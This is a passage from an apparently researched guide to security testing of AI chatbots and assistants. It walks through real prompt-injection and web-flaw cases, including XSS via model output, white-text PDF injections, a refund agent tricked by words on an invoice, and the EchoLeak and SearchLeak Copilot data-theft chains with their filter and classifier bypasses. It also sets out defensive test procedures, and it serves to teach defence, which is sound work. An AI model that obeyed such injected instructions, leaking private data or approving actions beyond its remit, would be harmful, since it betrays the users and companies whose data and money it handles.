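The repair is also conventional and doesn't require the model to resist prompt injection. The software can encode each answer before displaying it, replacing the characters that mark HTML tags so that the browser shows them as ordinary text. If the developers need links, the model could return the number of a help article, and ordinary code could build the link. A content security policy, which limits which scripts the browser may run, adds a second barrier.

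The AI module for Drupal, a widely used system for building websites, had the same flaw. Drupal issued a security advisory in December 2025 because the module did not filter model responses well enough (Drupal, 2025). The injection could come from content other users had written, so the victim didn't have to type anything unusual.

### Reaching another person's browser

The fourth finding could have given an attacker the missing way to reach a victim. Eurostar gave each conversation and message a UUID, a long identifier that is very hard to guess if random, but the server also accepted values such as "1" and "hello". Donald suggested that an attacker might plant a script in one conversation and reuse its identifier so that the script appeared in another customer's chat.

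Donald showed only that the server accepted the odd values. Pen Test Partners did not try to open other people's conversations, which mldangelo says would have been out of scope. The attack would also require Eurostar to store chats and display them again, and he could not see whether it did. In a commissioned test, a tester could have answered much of this in minutes by starting a chat in one browser and submitting its identifier from another. Conventional testers routinely do this when they look for broken access control.

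The French security firm Quarkslab did complete such a chain on a customer's live system, and describes the attack using a mock-up of a medical assistant. The model's answers could run as script, and the script could read the session cookie, which keeps a user logged in. Each conversation had a predictable web address, and the server never checked who owned the conversation. An attacker could put the script in a conversation and send the conversation's address to an administrator. If the administrator opened it, the attacker received the cookie and could take over the whole platform.

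Lenovo's customer service chatbot, Lena, had a similar flaw. Cybernews' *Lenovo “Lena” AI Chatbot Exploited via XSS Prompt Injection* (2025) reported in August that a single prompt could make the chatbot produce code that stole session cookies. The 400-character prompt began with a harmless request for a laptop's specifications, according to ITPro's *Flaw in Lenovo’s customer service AI chatbot*. The prompt then asked the chatbot to convert its answer into HTML and other formats.

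*Lenovo’s Customer Service AI Chatbot Got Tricked Into Revealing Sensitive Information* (Fisher, 2025) explains that the stolen cookies belonged to Lenovo's support agents. The script must have run in an agent's browser, presumably when the agent opened the chat. With such a cookie, an attacker could enter the support system without a password and read live chats. Cybernews also warned that an attacker might move further into the company's network. Lenovo has since taken steps to protect its systems.

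Lenovo and Eurostar both displayed a model's output unsafely, but Lenovo's flaw was far more serious because it exposed someone other than the attacker. Testers who find self-XSS in a chatbot should therefore ask who else will see the conversation. Support staff are likely to, since many chatbots transfer difficult customers to them.

A script can also reach a victim through material that the chatbot reads. Positive Security's *Banking AI XSS* (2026) describes a test of an assistant at the firm's own bank. The testers found a self-XSS attack in two minutes, then hid the script in white text in a PDF. If a customer had uploaded the file and asked the assistant to add the payee named in it, the script would have hijacked their banking session.

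They also split a script between the reference texts of two one-cent bank transfers. Payment references cannot contain the angle brackets that HTML needs, so the testers wrote substitutes and asked the model to convert them back. This got around a restriction that would probably have stopped the attack on an ordinary web page. In the recorded demonstration, the testers did not rely on the transfers alone but repeated some of the instructions in their own prompt. Their script retrieved only the user's email address, and a thief would still have had to get past the bank's extra login checks to empty the account.

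### The dispute over disclosure

Donald emailed his report to Eurostar's disclosure address on 11 June 2025 and wrote again a week later, but received no reply. On 7 July Ken Munro, Pen Test Partners' managing partner, contacted Eurostar's head of security on LinkedIn. According to The Register's *Pen testers accused of 'blackmail' over Eurostar AI flaws*, Munro was told about a week later to use the disclosure programme, which Donald had already done. On 31 July Pen Test Partners learned that Eurostar had no record of the report. Eurostar had outsourced the programme after Donald's first email and replaced the address with an online form.

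Pen Test Partners says that during these exchanges a Eurostar security executive suggested the firm's persistence could be seen as blackmail. Donald replied in his blog post that blackmail requires a threat and that the firm had made none. SiliconANGLE's *Researchers say Eurostar accused them of blackmail over AI chatbot flaw disclosure* (2025) reports that Eurostar later acknowledged it had overlooked the original email.

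In City AM's *Eurostar’s new AI chatbot left customers exposed*, Eurostar called the chatbot an experimental service and said that no sensitive customer data was at risk, because a customer login protects all of it. Nothing in Donald's findings contradicts that. Eurostar also said that it encourages responsible disclosure and had promptly addressed any issues found during early testing. The claim of promptness is hard to reconcile with the seven weeks in which the company could not find the report, unless it was counting only from the day it found it.

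It is also unclear how complete the fixes were. Willing reports that Pen Test Partners confirmed them before publishing, but Donald wrote that he didn't know how Eurostar had fixed the flaws or whether it had fully fixed them all. Perhaps he knew only that his old attacks had stopped working, which is weak evidence that a prompt injection flaw has been fixed.

Positive Security had a better experience reporting the flaw to its bank. It sent the report on 13 July 2026 and followed up two days later. The bank acknowledged the report within ten minutes and announced a fix about two and a half hours after that. A quick retest suggested that the assistant now encoded its answers.

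Even so, the bank at first classified the flaw as affecting only the reporter's own account, and corrected this after the testers explained. This mistake is easy to make with chatbot reports, because the first evidence is often just odd output in the reporter's own chat window. A company therefore needs someone reading its disclosure mail who can ask what else the output might reach. If the disclosure address changes, the company should keep forwarding mail from the old one.

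## Company chat platforms with document upload: usd HeroLab's tests

Many companies now run chat platforms for their own staff, and unlike Eurostar's chatbot, these platforms hold many private files that could leak. Employees upload contracts and reports, ask questions about them and set up personal chatbots for recurring tasks. Companies often host these platforms themselves to keep their data from being used to train a public model.

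usd HeroLab, usd AG's testing team, has tested many of these platforms. Roitburd and Kimmes (2026), in *Assessing the Security of AI Chatbots*, name the three kinds of flaw the team met most often: prompt injection, broken access control and SQL injection. They illustrate each with one case. They don't give the number of platforms or the share that had each flaw, and their employer sells these tests and chose which findings to publish. The cases are therefore good evidence of how such flaws work, but not of how common they are.

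### White text in a PDF

One system let users upload documents and used the contents in the chatbot's answers. Its developers had treated uploaded files only as information. The testers made a PDF containing an instruction in white text on a white background. Software that extracts text from a PDF usually ignores the text's colour, so the model received the instruction along with the rest of the text, and the testers' link appeared in the chatbot's answers. A criminal could use such a link for phishing.

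The platform had made the attack easier by putting the extracted text into the system prompt, which models learn to obey above other text. Whoever wrote the PDF was in effect writing as the developer. *From the AI Red Teaming Diary* (Nastaj, 2025) describes the same mistake on a bank's platform for building assistants. Nastaj asked a test assistant to write something terrible about the bank. It refused when he put the request in the instructions field but complied when he put it in the name field. The platform added the name to the system prompt but sent the instructions as part of the user's message. Presumably the developers had thought of the name as only a label.

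Keeping uploaded text out of the system prompt removes this extra authority, but the text still reaches the model. Roitburd and Kimmes suggest adding a guardrail model that checks each question together with its answer. OWASP's *LLM08:2025 Vector and Embedding Weaknesses* also recommends extraction tools that detect hidden content. Such a tool would catch white text, but not an instruction in ordinary black type on page 40 of a contract, where users are unlikely to see it, so testers should try both.

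As with Eurostar's self-XSS, testers should also establish whether the attack can harm anyone but the attacker. In a realistic attack, the victim uploads a brochure from a supplier or asks about a file in a shared folder. Roitburd and Kimmes do not report whether their link reached another user.

### Editing someone else's chatbot

On another platform, employees could create their own chatbots and choose who could use them. The server numbered the chatbots sequentially. It seems the developers assumed that people would edit only the chatbots they could see on their screens.

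Logged in as an ordinary user, the testers asked the server which chatbots they could use. It listed two, numbered 130 and 132. They then sent a request to edit chatbot 134, which was not on the list, adding a user to the people allowed to open it. The server confirmed the change. When they asked for the list again about two minutes later, it included chatbot 134.

An attacker could have done this to every chatbot on the platform, including those containing confidential documents. Since the request also carried the chatbot's settings, they could probably have changed how a colleague's chatbot answered.

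Testers call this an insecure direct object reference (IDOR), which means the server accepts an identifier without checking whether the user has a right to the object it identifies. Quarkslab used one to deliver its script to an administrator. The remedy is for the server to check the user's rights on every request. Roitburd and Kimmes recommend either an access matrix of who may do what or one central mechanism for the whole application.

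Long random identifiers would make guessing impractical, but they cannot replace the check because identifiers leak. At a logistics company, Nastaj found other clients' identifiers in a script that the website sent to every visitor. He had already noticed that certain special characters in a chat message triggered an error message containing the client's internal settings. When he resent the chat message with another client's identifier, the settings included a secret key for a Copilot service.

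### A database query that opened every file

A third application let users ask questions about a document they had uploaded. With each question, the browser sent the document's identifier, and the server inserted it directly into the SQL query that fetched the document. This was safe only if the identifier came unaltered from the application's own page.

The testers first asked for "the secret password" in a document that didn't contain one, and the chatbot correctly replied that it had found no answer. Then they edited the identifier in the request, using the same trick as in the energy supplier's search box. This made the database return all the documents, so the chatbot could answer from unrelated files. An attacker could have read everything anyone had uploaded.

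The identifier was 64 characters long, so nobody could have guessed another document's. The injection made guessing unnecessary.

Parameterised queries fix this, as on any website. But unless the server also checks who owns the document, a user who learns the identifier of a colleague's file can still open it. A retest should therefore try a valid document identifier from another account as well as the old attack. In the published request, the browser also sends the conversation history and a field called "main_prompt". Roitburd and Kimmes do not discuss these fields, but after the Eurostar case a tester would want to check whether the server accepts them without validation.

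Developers can also parameterise only part of a query. CodeWall's *How We Hacked McKinsey's AI Platform* (2026) describes an attack on Lilli, the consulting firm McKinsey's internal chat platform. CodeWall's automated testing agent found public documentation for more than 200 endpoints (addresses where the platform accepts requests), 22 of which required no login. One of those 22 stored employees' searches. Its developers had parameterised the values in each request but inserted the field names directly into the SQL. Over 15 attempts, the agent used error messages to work out the query's structure, until it received live data. According to CodeWall, the database held 46.5 million chat messages, and the agent could reach 728,000 files.

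Lilli's system prompts were in the same database, and the flaw allowed writing as well as reading. An attacker could have changed the instructions Lilli used to answer every employee without using prompt injection, though CodeWall does not report changing any. McKinsey told The Stack that it fixed the flaw within hours and found no evidence that the researcher or any other unauthorised person had accessed client data. CodeWall says it accessed only what it needed to confirm the flaws, so it may have counted most of the records without opening them.

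### What typing into the chat box misses

The testers did not have to fool a model in any of these attacks on chatbot numbers and database queries. In the test of the numbered chatbots, they sent requests to the part of the server that manages settings. In the document case, the model worked correctly both times, answering from whatever the software supplied.

A tester who only types into the chat box would probably miss both flaws. The page would send any SQL typed there as part of the question, but the vulnerable value was in a separate field that the page filled in automatically. Asking the model to "open chatbot 134" would also fail if the model had no tool for editing chatbots.

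To find such flaws, testers record the requests the browser sends while they upload, share, rename and delete items. They then repeat each request with another user's identifier, with unexpected characters in every field, and without a login. These tests may still miss some flaws. CodeWall's founder, Paul Price, told The Stack that outside penetration tests had missed Lilli's flaw for more than two years and that ZAP, a common open-source scanner, missed it too. Price sells an alternative to both, but his account is plausible, since a tool that attacks only field values would not find a weakness in the field names.

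### How far the access rule reaches

Roitburd and Kimmes's "golden rule" is that the model must never have access to more than its user has. In practice, the software searches for documents with the permissions of the person asking. Even if an employee without access to the payroll file succeeds with a prompt injection, the chatbot can't reveal the file, because the model never receives it.

If the application enforces the permission rule only through a condition in its SQL query, an injection like the one above can cancel that condition. Some databases can add the condition to every query themselves, regardless of what the application sends, which gives better protection.

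The rule offers little protection when an attacker writes the text and an authorised person reads the answer. The victim of the white-text PDF may have been authorised to open it, and the model needed no extra access to show them a phishing link. Hensitskyi (2026), in *The Hidden Risk of Corporate AI Models*, tested an AI agent in a web-based text editor and got it to turn document text into a script that ran in the panel of proposed changes. The script sent the user's session identifier to the testers' server. The agent had refused direct requests but complied after a series of neutral ones. The testers typed these requests themselves, so a real attacker would need the victim to load the text and, most likely, to cooperate further without realising it.

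An authorised user's assistant can also leak data to someone else. In *Enterprise AI Must Enforce Participant-Aware Access Control*, Bhatt, Rajore and colleagues (2025) imagine Bob hiding an instruction in a document he is writing with Alice. When Alice asks the assistant to improve the text, it looks up a confidential figure in files that only she may read and puts it in an innocent-looking sentence, where Bob later finds it. In an email version of the attack, revenue of $7 million becomes a suggestion to meet on 7 May. Alice might approve that sentence even after reading it carefully, and the assistant never exceeds her permissions.

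Bhatt and colleagues at Microsoft would therefore have the software check the permissions of everyone involved. For a document that Alice shares with Bob, the assistant could use only files that both may read, unless Alice expressly agreed to more. This would make the assistant less useful, especially if Bob works for another company and can read almost none of the files. David C would limit the model according to who wrote the text it is reading, rather than who will see the result. Either check would keep the figure out in Bob's case.

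usd HeroLab also warns that a model fine-tuned (trained further) on a company's personnel files may reveal their contents to anyone who uses it. Permission checks during the search cannot prevent this because the information is already in the model. usd HeroLab therefore recommends giving a fine-tuned model only to people who are allowed to read every document used to train it.

### Testing separation between users

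In RAG, the search ranks passages by how well they match the question. The payroll file is the best match for a question about salaries, no matter who asks. Arceo and Narsing (2026), in *Securing the Agent*, write the missing requirement as a formula. When user *u* sends query *q*, the system may return document *d* only if

relevance(*q*, *d*) > θ and P(*u*, *d*) = permit,

where θ is the minimum relevance and P is the access policy. Ordinary search software tests only the first condition.

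To measure the effect of a permission check, the researchers created 100 documents for each of three fictional departments: finance, engineering and legal. They then sent 300 queries in which a user from one department asked for another department's documents. Without the check, 98–100% of the queries returned at least one forbidden passage. With it, none did. Ninety prompt injections also failed to retrieve anything forbidden, since the check did not depend on the model. The documents were artificial and had correct ownership labels, and the researchers help develop the software they tested. A real company's labels may be wrong, which is one reason to test the finished product.

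The method comes from web testing. OWASP's *Testing for Insecure Direct Object References (OTG-AUTHZ-004)* advises using at least two accounts that own different things, which saves the testers from guessing identifiers. For a RAG platform, the test could go like this:

1. **Plant a marker.** Create two ordinary accounts, Anna and Ben. Upload a document that only Anna may read, containing an invented fact such as "The Heron project has a budget of €83,212". The number must appear nowhere else.
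2. **Check that the search works.** Ask about the budget as Anna. If the chatbot can't find the figure for her, its failure to find it for Ben proves nothing.
3. **Ask as Ben.** Start a new conversation and ask the same question, then try broader ones, such as a request to list all current projects. Ben must never type the figure himself, or the chatbot may simply repeat it.
4. **Read the logs.** Look for Anna's document among the passages that the software retrieved for Ben. If it is there but the answer leaves it out, only the model's discretion protected the document, and the test has failed.
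5. **Go around the chat.** Using Ben's login, request Anna's document, its preview, her conversations and her chatbots by their identifiers.
6. **Change the permissions.** Share the document with Ben, confirm that he can find the figure, then withdraw access and ask again in a new conversation. Repeat after deleting the document. An old copy may survive in the search index or a cache.

The testers should then swap the accounts, and add an administrator and a second department if the platform has them.

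The fourth step matters because some products search first and check permissions afterwards. *Protection Is Not One Event* (2026), a survey of research on protecting RAG, cites a study by Namboothiri in which this order exposed unauthorised text in 86.1% of queries. But when Arceo and Narsing tested a filter that ran after the search, it let no unauthorised text through. The two studies may count exposure at different points, since a passage the filter removes has already left the database.

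Filtering after the search can also leave users with too few results. If the search returns five passages and four belong to other departments, the user gets only one. In Arceo and Narsing's test, the share of relevant passages that reached the user among the top five fell from 100% in a collection of 100 passages to 0.2% in one of 50,000. Users of such a product would complain that it can't find their own files, and a developer might be tempted to loosen the check. Applying permissions during the search avoids the problem.

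### Two cases of harm without a data breach

A platform can pass every step of that test and still do damage. The consulting firm Kroll assessed more than 100 products with generative AI components in 2025 and describes a handful of these cases in *Uncovering LLM Vulnerabilities* (2026). Like usd AG, Kroll sells these tests and chose what to publish. It doesn't report how many attempts its attacks took.

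One client, an online pharmacy, had an assistant that answered questions about medicines from a database of drug fact sheets and cited the sheets it used. A filter checked each question first and blocked those that looked like attacks. Kroll's testers bypassed the filter, using a method they don't disclose, and made the assistant give inaccurate drug information. They needed no secret data, since the fact sheets come with every prescription. The assistant could therefore comply with the golden rule and still endanger a patient.

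How serious this is depends on whether the false answer can reach anyone but the attacker. The filter examined what users typed, so the testers presumably typed their injection, which a patient has no reason to do. An attacker would need another way to reach patients, such as a tampered fact sheet or a link to a shared conversation, and Kroll doesn't mention one. Testers of a similar product should look for such routes before they rate the finding. They also need a list of questions with answers approved by a pharmacist, because a security tester may not recognise a wrong dose.

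The other client, a retailer, let customers request a refund by uploading a picture of their receipt or invoice. An AI agent checked the image against the purchase record. If everything matched, it refunded the customer automatically, and if something looked wrong, it sent the claim to an employee. Kroll's testers placed certain words over the image of an invoice, and the agent approved the refund immediately instead of sending it for review.

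This attack doesn't need a second person to open a file or click a link. The dishonest customer uploads the image and collects the money, and can try again with different wording if the first attempt fails. A filter that checks only typed messages would miss the words in the picture.

The refund process also broke the golden rule by design, because the agent could approve refunds and the customer could not. A safer version would use the model only to read the order number, date and amount from the image. Ordinary code would look up the order, compare the details, check for an earlier refund and decide whether to pay. Words added to the image might still make the model misread a number, but a wrong number should fail the comparison and send the claim to an employee.

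To test either version, the testers should use a test payment account and submit the same faulty invoice with and without the added words. If the agent approves both, customers can get improper refunds without any prompt injection, which is a different problem for the retailer.

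## An assistant with access to email and files: EchoLeak

Microsoft 365 Copilot answers an employee's questions by searching their mailbox, OneDrive storage, Office documents, internal SharePoint sites and Teams messages, then passing what it finds to a language model. It retrieves only what the employee has permission to open, so it follows usd HeroLab's golden rule. In January 2025 the research team Aim Labs told Microsoft that an outsider could still steal data through Copilot by sending one email.

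The team named the attack EchoLeak and called it "zero-click" because the victim didn't have to open the email or click on anything. Microsoft finished fixing the flaw on its own servers in May, and Aim Labs published the attack on 11 June. The flaw is listed as CVE-2025-32711 in the public catalogue of known vulnerabilities. Microsoft said no customers had been affected.

Ravia (2025), who heads the Aim Labs team that discovered EchoLeak, describes it in *Breaking down ‘EchoLeak’, the First Zero-Click AI Vulnerability Enabling Data Exfiltration*. The team now belongs to the network security company Cato Networks. Some web pages wrongly credit the discovery to Reddy and Gujral (2025), who wrote *EchoLeak*, a later case study from George Washington University. Reddy and Gujral credit Aim Labs and state that they worked from public material and did not reproduce the attack.

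### From an email to the attacker's server

Only employees can talk to a company's Copilot, but anyone can send an employee an email. The EchoLeak email contained only text, so a virus scanner had no malicious attachment to find.

The email does nothing until Copilot retrieves it. Ravia didn't know exactly how Copilot's search works, so the team assumed a common design. The software turns each passage into a list of numbers representing its meaning, then picks the passages whose numbers are closest to the question's. An email about one subject would match only questions about that subject, but such software usually splits a long email into chunks and represents each separately. The team therefore filled the email with many sections, each presented as a guide to something staff often ask about, such as onboarding or leave of absence, and repeated the attack instructions in every section. If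 an employee asked about taking leave, Copilot could then retrieve the attacker's text. Ravia calls this "RAG spraying" and reports that it worked for various topics, but gives no success rate.

A permission check could not stop this step, because the email was in the employee's own mailbox. Copilot had no rule that kept a stranger's email out of an answer about company policy.

Microsoft had classifiers meant to catch injected instructions before they reached the model. The team got past them by addressing the instructions to the human recipient and never mentioning AI or Copilot. Ravia blames the classifiers' failure on a shortage of good training data about real attacks. More data might help, but ordinary office mail is full of instructions, such as requests to collect some figures and put them in a form. A classifier strict enough to stop EchoLeak would probably block some of these ordinary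 emails too.

Next, the attacker's email instructed the model to choose the most sensitive information in its input, so the attacker didn't need to know what the company's secrets were. The input might include the earlier conversation, files retrieved for the question and details such as the user's name. No control applied at this step, because Copilot had checked that the employee could see each item, but not whether an outsider's email should influence what happened to it.

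The attacker could steal only data already in the model's input, so what was exposed depended on what the employee had been asking about. Ravia says no administrator setting could have prevented the attack. However, Microsoft lets customers use sensitivity labels to keep some files out of Copilot's summaries, which might have reduced the data available to steal.

The attacker still needed a way to get the data out. Copilot could not send email by itself, but its answers could contain links. The attacker instructed the model to write a link to the attacker's server with the secret at the end of the address. If anyone clicked the link, the server would record the secret in its log.

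Copilot had a filter that removed external links, but it recognised only one way of writing them. Models often format their answers in Markdown, a notation that the chat page turns into headings, links and images. A Markdown link usually has its address directly after the linked words. It can instead have a label there, with the address further down, like an endnote. The filter missed this second form, but the page still turned it into a working link.

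This version of the attack still needed a click. The team removed that requirement by using an image, which a browser requests as soon as it displays the page. The filter also missed images written in the endnote form.

The last control was the content security policy on Copilot's web page, which limited the domains from which the browser could load images. The attacker's server wasn't on the list, but many Microsoft domains were. On one of them, a Teams service accepted a web address and fetched whatever was there. The browser requested the image from Teams, as the policy allowed, and Teams then requested the attacker's address, which contained the secret. The policy didn't block this second request because it applied only to the browser, not to Microsoft's server. The team had already found a similar service in SharePoint, but that one worked only if the victim accepted an invitation to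 the attacker's site.

The email also told its "recipient" never to mention the email, supposedly for compliance reasons, and Copilot left it out of the cited sources. If ordinary code had built the source list from the search results, the model could not have omitted an entry.

### Is an "LLM scope violation" anything new?

Ravia argues that "indirect prompt injection" is too broad a name for what happened and proposes "LLM scope violation", which means that instructions from an untrusted source make the model use trusted data in its input without the user's explicit consent. Ravia compares this with buffer overflows, a family of memory errors. Engineers named one type "stack overflow", and Ravia thinks the name helped them develop a specific defence, the stack canary, which is a check value that reveals when a program has overwritten nearby memory. Ravia hopes for similarly specific defences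 against scope violations, and Aim sold such a defence.

Willison (2025) commented on the day of the disclosure that EchoLeak showed no new pattern and needed no new term, because it had the same cause as any other prompt injection.

Willison is right about the cause, but the term "scope violation" could still be useful in a test report because it names one kind of consequence. The white text that put a phishing link into a chatbot's answer was an indirect injection but not a scope violation, because it used no private data. Testers can check for scope violations separately by planting a marker in a private file and seeing whether an outside email can make the model use it. If it can, they should report this even if the marker never leaves the product, since someone may later find a way to extract the data.

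The comparison with stack canaries is less convincing. A canary detects a definite event in memory, whereas a scope violation depends on what the user wanted. Suppose a supplier's email asks for a delivery date and an employee tells Copilot to answer it from the internal schedule. An outsider's text has then led the model to use private data, but with the employee's consent. A detector would need to track both where each piece of text came from and what the employee asked for.

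### SearchLeak, a year later

On 15 June 2026 the data security company Varonis published another chain of flaws in the same product. According to *SearchLeak* (2026), the victim had to click a link, but the link led to a genuine Microsoft address, so checking the domain would not have helped.

The link opened Copilot's search page with the query already filled in, as links to search pages often do. Copilot treated the query as a prompt and ran it immediately. The attacker's text therefore arrived as the user's own request, whereas EchoLeak's came in a retrieved document. A defence that marks outside documents as untrusted would not have marked this text.

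Web testers may notice a resemblance to cross-site request forgery, in which an attacker's page or link makes a logged-in browser send a request the user never intended. An obvious fix is to put the text in the search box and wait for the user to press Enter.

The injected prompt told Copilot to search the victim's mailbox, take the title of an email and put it in the address of an image. In Varonis' example, the title contained a security code. SearchLeak's attacker could choose what to look for, while EchoLeak's was limited to what was in the conversation.

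Copilot defended against HTML in its answers by wrapping each answer so that the browser displayed the code as text. However, it did this only once the answer was complete. While the answer was still appearing on the screen, the browser interpreted the HTML and requested the image. Programmers call this a race condition because the result depends on which of two events happens first.

The page's content security policy again blocked the attacker's server but allowed Bing, Microsoft's search engine. Bing's image search fetches a picture from an address the user supplies. Bing's request for the picture therefore sent the email's title to the attacker, as Teams had sent EchoLeak's secret. This was a server-side request forgery, like the flaw in the video product that Microsoft's red team tested.

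Varonis describes the race condition and the forgery as classic web bugs and the prompt in the link as the new part. A web tester could have found both web bugs without attacking the model, by asking Copilot for an image as an ordinary user and watching what the browser sent. Varonis also points out that the chain needed all three flaws, so fixing any one of them would have stopped it. The other two would still have been available to later attackers.

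### What each repair left open

This kind of data theft was known before 2025. Embrace The Red's *Microsoft Copilot* describes an attack on Microsoft 365 Copilot that used a malicious email to steal personal information. Microsoft received the full attack chain in February 2024. That June, Willison (2024) described how GitHub had fixed a similar leak in its coding assistant by blocking images from untrusted domains, and listed five earlier products with the same problem.

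A month after EchoLeak's disclosure, Microsoft wrote that it responds to a report by protecting against the general class of problem, including variants. SearchLeak suggests that this is difficult. Ravia had published Copilot's list of allowed image domains in 2025, and Bing was on it. A thorough search for variants would have checked every domain on that list for services that fetch URLs supplied by outsiders.

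In August 2026, *CoSnitch* (Varonis, 2026) described a one-click attack on the consumer version of Copilot. On 3 December, the team that had found EchoLeak published three new zero-click attack chains in Microsoft 365 Copilot, which *ReLeak* (Simonovich, 2026) presents as a sequel. All three began with an unread email that Copilot retrieved while answering a legitimate request (AIAIAI.FYI, *Cato AI Labs details three ReLeak zero-click attacks on Microsoft 365 Copilot*, 2026).

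| Attack | Victim's part | How the instructions got in | How the data got out | Repaired |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EchoLeak | Ask Copilot a question | Email | Image, relayed by Teams | May 2025 |
| SearchLeak | Click a link | Prompt in the link | Image, relayed by Bing | By June 2026 |
| CoSnitch | Click a link | Prompt in the link | Copilot fetched a web address itself | August 2026 |
| ReLeak | Ask Copilot for something | Email | Image, link to a saved file, or code | September and November 2026 |

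Nexo Causal's *ReLeak* (2026) reports that the attack's image again passed through Bing. Microsoft made the first ReLeak repair on 17 September, so attackers could apparently still use Bing as a relay three months after Varonis published SearchLeak. CoSnitch took even longer to repair. Microsoft released the patches eight months after Varonis reported it in December 2025.

*An Unread Email Could Turn Microsoft 365 Copilot Into a Data Thief* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Cato's researchers concluded "too little progress has been made" since EchoLeak. Cato and Varonis both sell protection for AI products, and neither knows how many other chains Microsoft has found and closed on its own. Researchers also have good reason to concentrate on Copilot, because so many companies use it. The four cases therefore can't show that Copilot is less secure than its competitors.

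They do show that a company can fix a reported attack chain but leave most of its links usable in the next one. A retest should therefore try each link separately. After EchoLeak, testers could have done this without a successful prompt injection by trying other ways of writing an image, checking whether the filter acted before the browser did, and looking for relays on every allowed domain.

### The lethal trifecta as a test procedure

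Five days after EchoLeak's disclosure, *The lethal trifecta for AI agents* (Willison, 2025) described three features shared by the products open to such attacks: access to private data, exposure to content that an attacker can influence, and the ability to communicate externally. Any product with all three is vulnerable to data theft. Willison lists more than a dozen products in which researchers have demonstrated such theft, including some from OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Slack. The vendors fixed almost all of these vulnerabilities promptly, usually by blocking the channel through which data could leave.

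The trifecta is narrower than Meta's Rule of Two, because it covers only theft and not harmful changes. This makes it easier to turn into a test. An email assistant is useless without private data, so the testers can concentrate on what comes in and what goes out:

1. **List every source.** Include anything the model reads that someone other than the user can write, such as emails, attachments, calendar invitations, shared files, messages from guests and web pages. SearchLeak adds prompts supplied by links. CoSnitch adds the assistant's long-term memory, because a web page that Copilot summarised could store an instruction there that stayed active in later conversations.

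2. **List every outward path.** Microsoft names images, clickable links, tools that can write somewhere public, and covert channels, in which an outsider learns something merely from whether a tool ran. The testers should add any function that fetches web pages, saves files or runs code. For each domain that the chat page may contact, they should look for a service that could act as a relay.

3. **Test the outward paths without an injection.** Put an invented marker, such as "HERON-4471", in a private test file. Then, as the file's owner, ask the assistant to display an image from the testers' server with the marker in its address. Watch the server's log and the browser's traffic as well as the screen, because SearchLeak's final answer showed only harmless text. Repeat this for each path, in every app that displays the assistant's answers.

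4. **Test the sources without private data.** From each source, try to make the assistant add an unusual word to its answer, as in the plan for the email assistant above.

5. **Test every pair.** From each source, try to send a marker out along each path. Use a new marker for every pair, so that an entry in the log shows which combination worked, and search for encoded versions as well.

With six sources and five outward paths, the last step has 30 pairs to test, and each needs several attempts. The third and fourth steps take only 11 tests and show which pairs to spend the most time on. They can't replace the last step, because a defence may depend on the combination. For instance, a product might block images only in answers that draw on outside email, or its classifier might check emails but not calendar invitations.

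The third step gives the most reliable results. If the assistant can't send the marker out even when its user asks it to, a cleverly worded email is unlikely to make it do so. If the marker gets out, the testers should report it even when all their injections fail. Willison notes that vendors often advertise guardrails that catch 95% of attacks, a rate he considers a failing grade in web security.

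Testers without access to the source code can also question the assistant about itself. Varonis' researchers repeatedly asked Copilot why a prompt in a link could not run automatically. Its answers included the name of an undocumented setting that Microsoft had supposedly disabled. When the researchers added the setting to a link, the prompt ran. They had to test Copilot's answer, just as testers have to verify a leaked system prompt.

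Sometimes the attacker can also reply through the outward path. In *Breaking the M365 Copilot Sandbox with ChatMate*, Lahav (2026) used a malicious document to open a live channel into a victim's Copilot session, so that an attacker could read each answer and choose the next question. Testers who find an open outward path should therefore check whether data can also come back through it.

### Designs that cut the whole path

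Microsoft distinguishes probabilistic defences, which make an attack less likely to succeed, from deterministic ones, which guarantee that a particular attack will fail. The classifier in the EchoLeak case was probabilistic. The link filter and the content security policy were deterministic, but their rules did not cover the endnote form of a link or a relay on an allowed domain.

Under a simpler rule that is easier to get right, the chat page would never turn anything the model writes into a link or an image. Ordinary code would build any link an answer needs, as suggested for Eurostar's chatbot. The endnote trick, the race condition and the relays would all fail, because the browser would never request an address that the model had written.

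Reddy and Gujral suggest a less restrictive version, in which images load only through a company server that accepts signed addresses. This would work as long as the software never signs an address that the model composed. They also provide a table of which defences would stop which steps of EchoLeak. They ran no experiments, so the table is theoretical, although one sentence refers to "our tests".

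Neither rule would have stopped CoSnitch, in which Copilot itself fetched the address. Developers could guard against this by letting the software fetch only addresses that appear in full in the user's message or in search results. This would block an address to which the model had added a password.

Asking the user for permission protects against some ways of leaking data better than others. Copilot in Outlook can draft an email, but the user has to send it, which gives them a chance to notice a strange recipient. An image, however, loads before the user can decide whether to allow it. Asking the user to approve a web address also offers little protection if the secret in it is encoded and looks like any other string of letters.

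Another option is to keep outside content away from private data. Reddy and Gujral propose that the assistant answer from internal sources by default and read outside email only when the user asks. The assistant would then never retrieve the attacker's guide when answering a question about leave. But employees often need both at once, for example to check a supplier's offer against the budget. The rule also would not have affected SearchLeak, because that attack involved no outside document.

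Some researchers want to keep the combination but control what can happen to it. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) explains two ideas used in such designs. One is to divide the work between two models. A privileged model plans the task and makes the tool calls but never reads untrusted text. A quarantined model reads the untrusted text but can only return values, such as a date or a summary. If an employee asks about leave, the privileged model might plan to search for documents, have the quarantined model summarise them, then display the summary. EchoLeak's email could make the summary wrong, but it couldn't add a step to the plan.

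That is not enough by itself, because the quarantined model might read the email together with a private file and put a secret in the summary. The other idea, information-flow control, addresses this by labeling each piece of data with its origin and passing the label on to anything derived from it. Before data goes somewhere sensitive, ordinary code checks the label. A summary that contains private data could appear on the employee's screen but not in an address on an outside server.

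CaMeL and FIDES combine the two ideas and have performed well on AgentDojo, a prompt injection benchmark. Microsoft developed FIDES, but in July 2025 presented it as research towards future defences, not as part of Copilot.

SearchLeak shows why both ideas are necessary. Its instructions arrived as the user's own request, so the privileged model would have accepted them and planned the theft. The labels could still have stopped the theft, because the email's title was private and the image address pointed outside the company.

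Labels have weaknesses too. Whether an action happens at all can reveal some information, and many systems tolerate a leak of one bit per run. An attacker who can repeat the run may collect many bits. *Confuse the Model, Control the Flow* (2026) notes that some forms of information-flow control therefore measure how much information escapes instead of only whether any does. Developers also tend to add exceptions to keep the product usable, such as letting an employee deliberately send a private figure to a supplier. *The LLMbda Calculus* advises reviewers to examine those exceptions closely, and a penetration tester could start by checking whether an outside email can trigger one.

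## Agents that run code: IBM Research's two tests

EchoLeak's attacker had to send a secret out in the address of an image because Copilot could not run a program. Many agents can run programs. A coding agent, for example, installs software, runs tests and edits files on someone's computer, so an attacker who steers it can do much of what a programmer using that computer could do.

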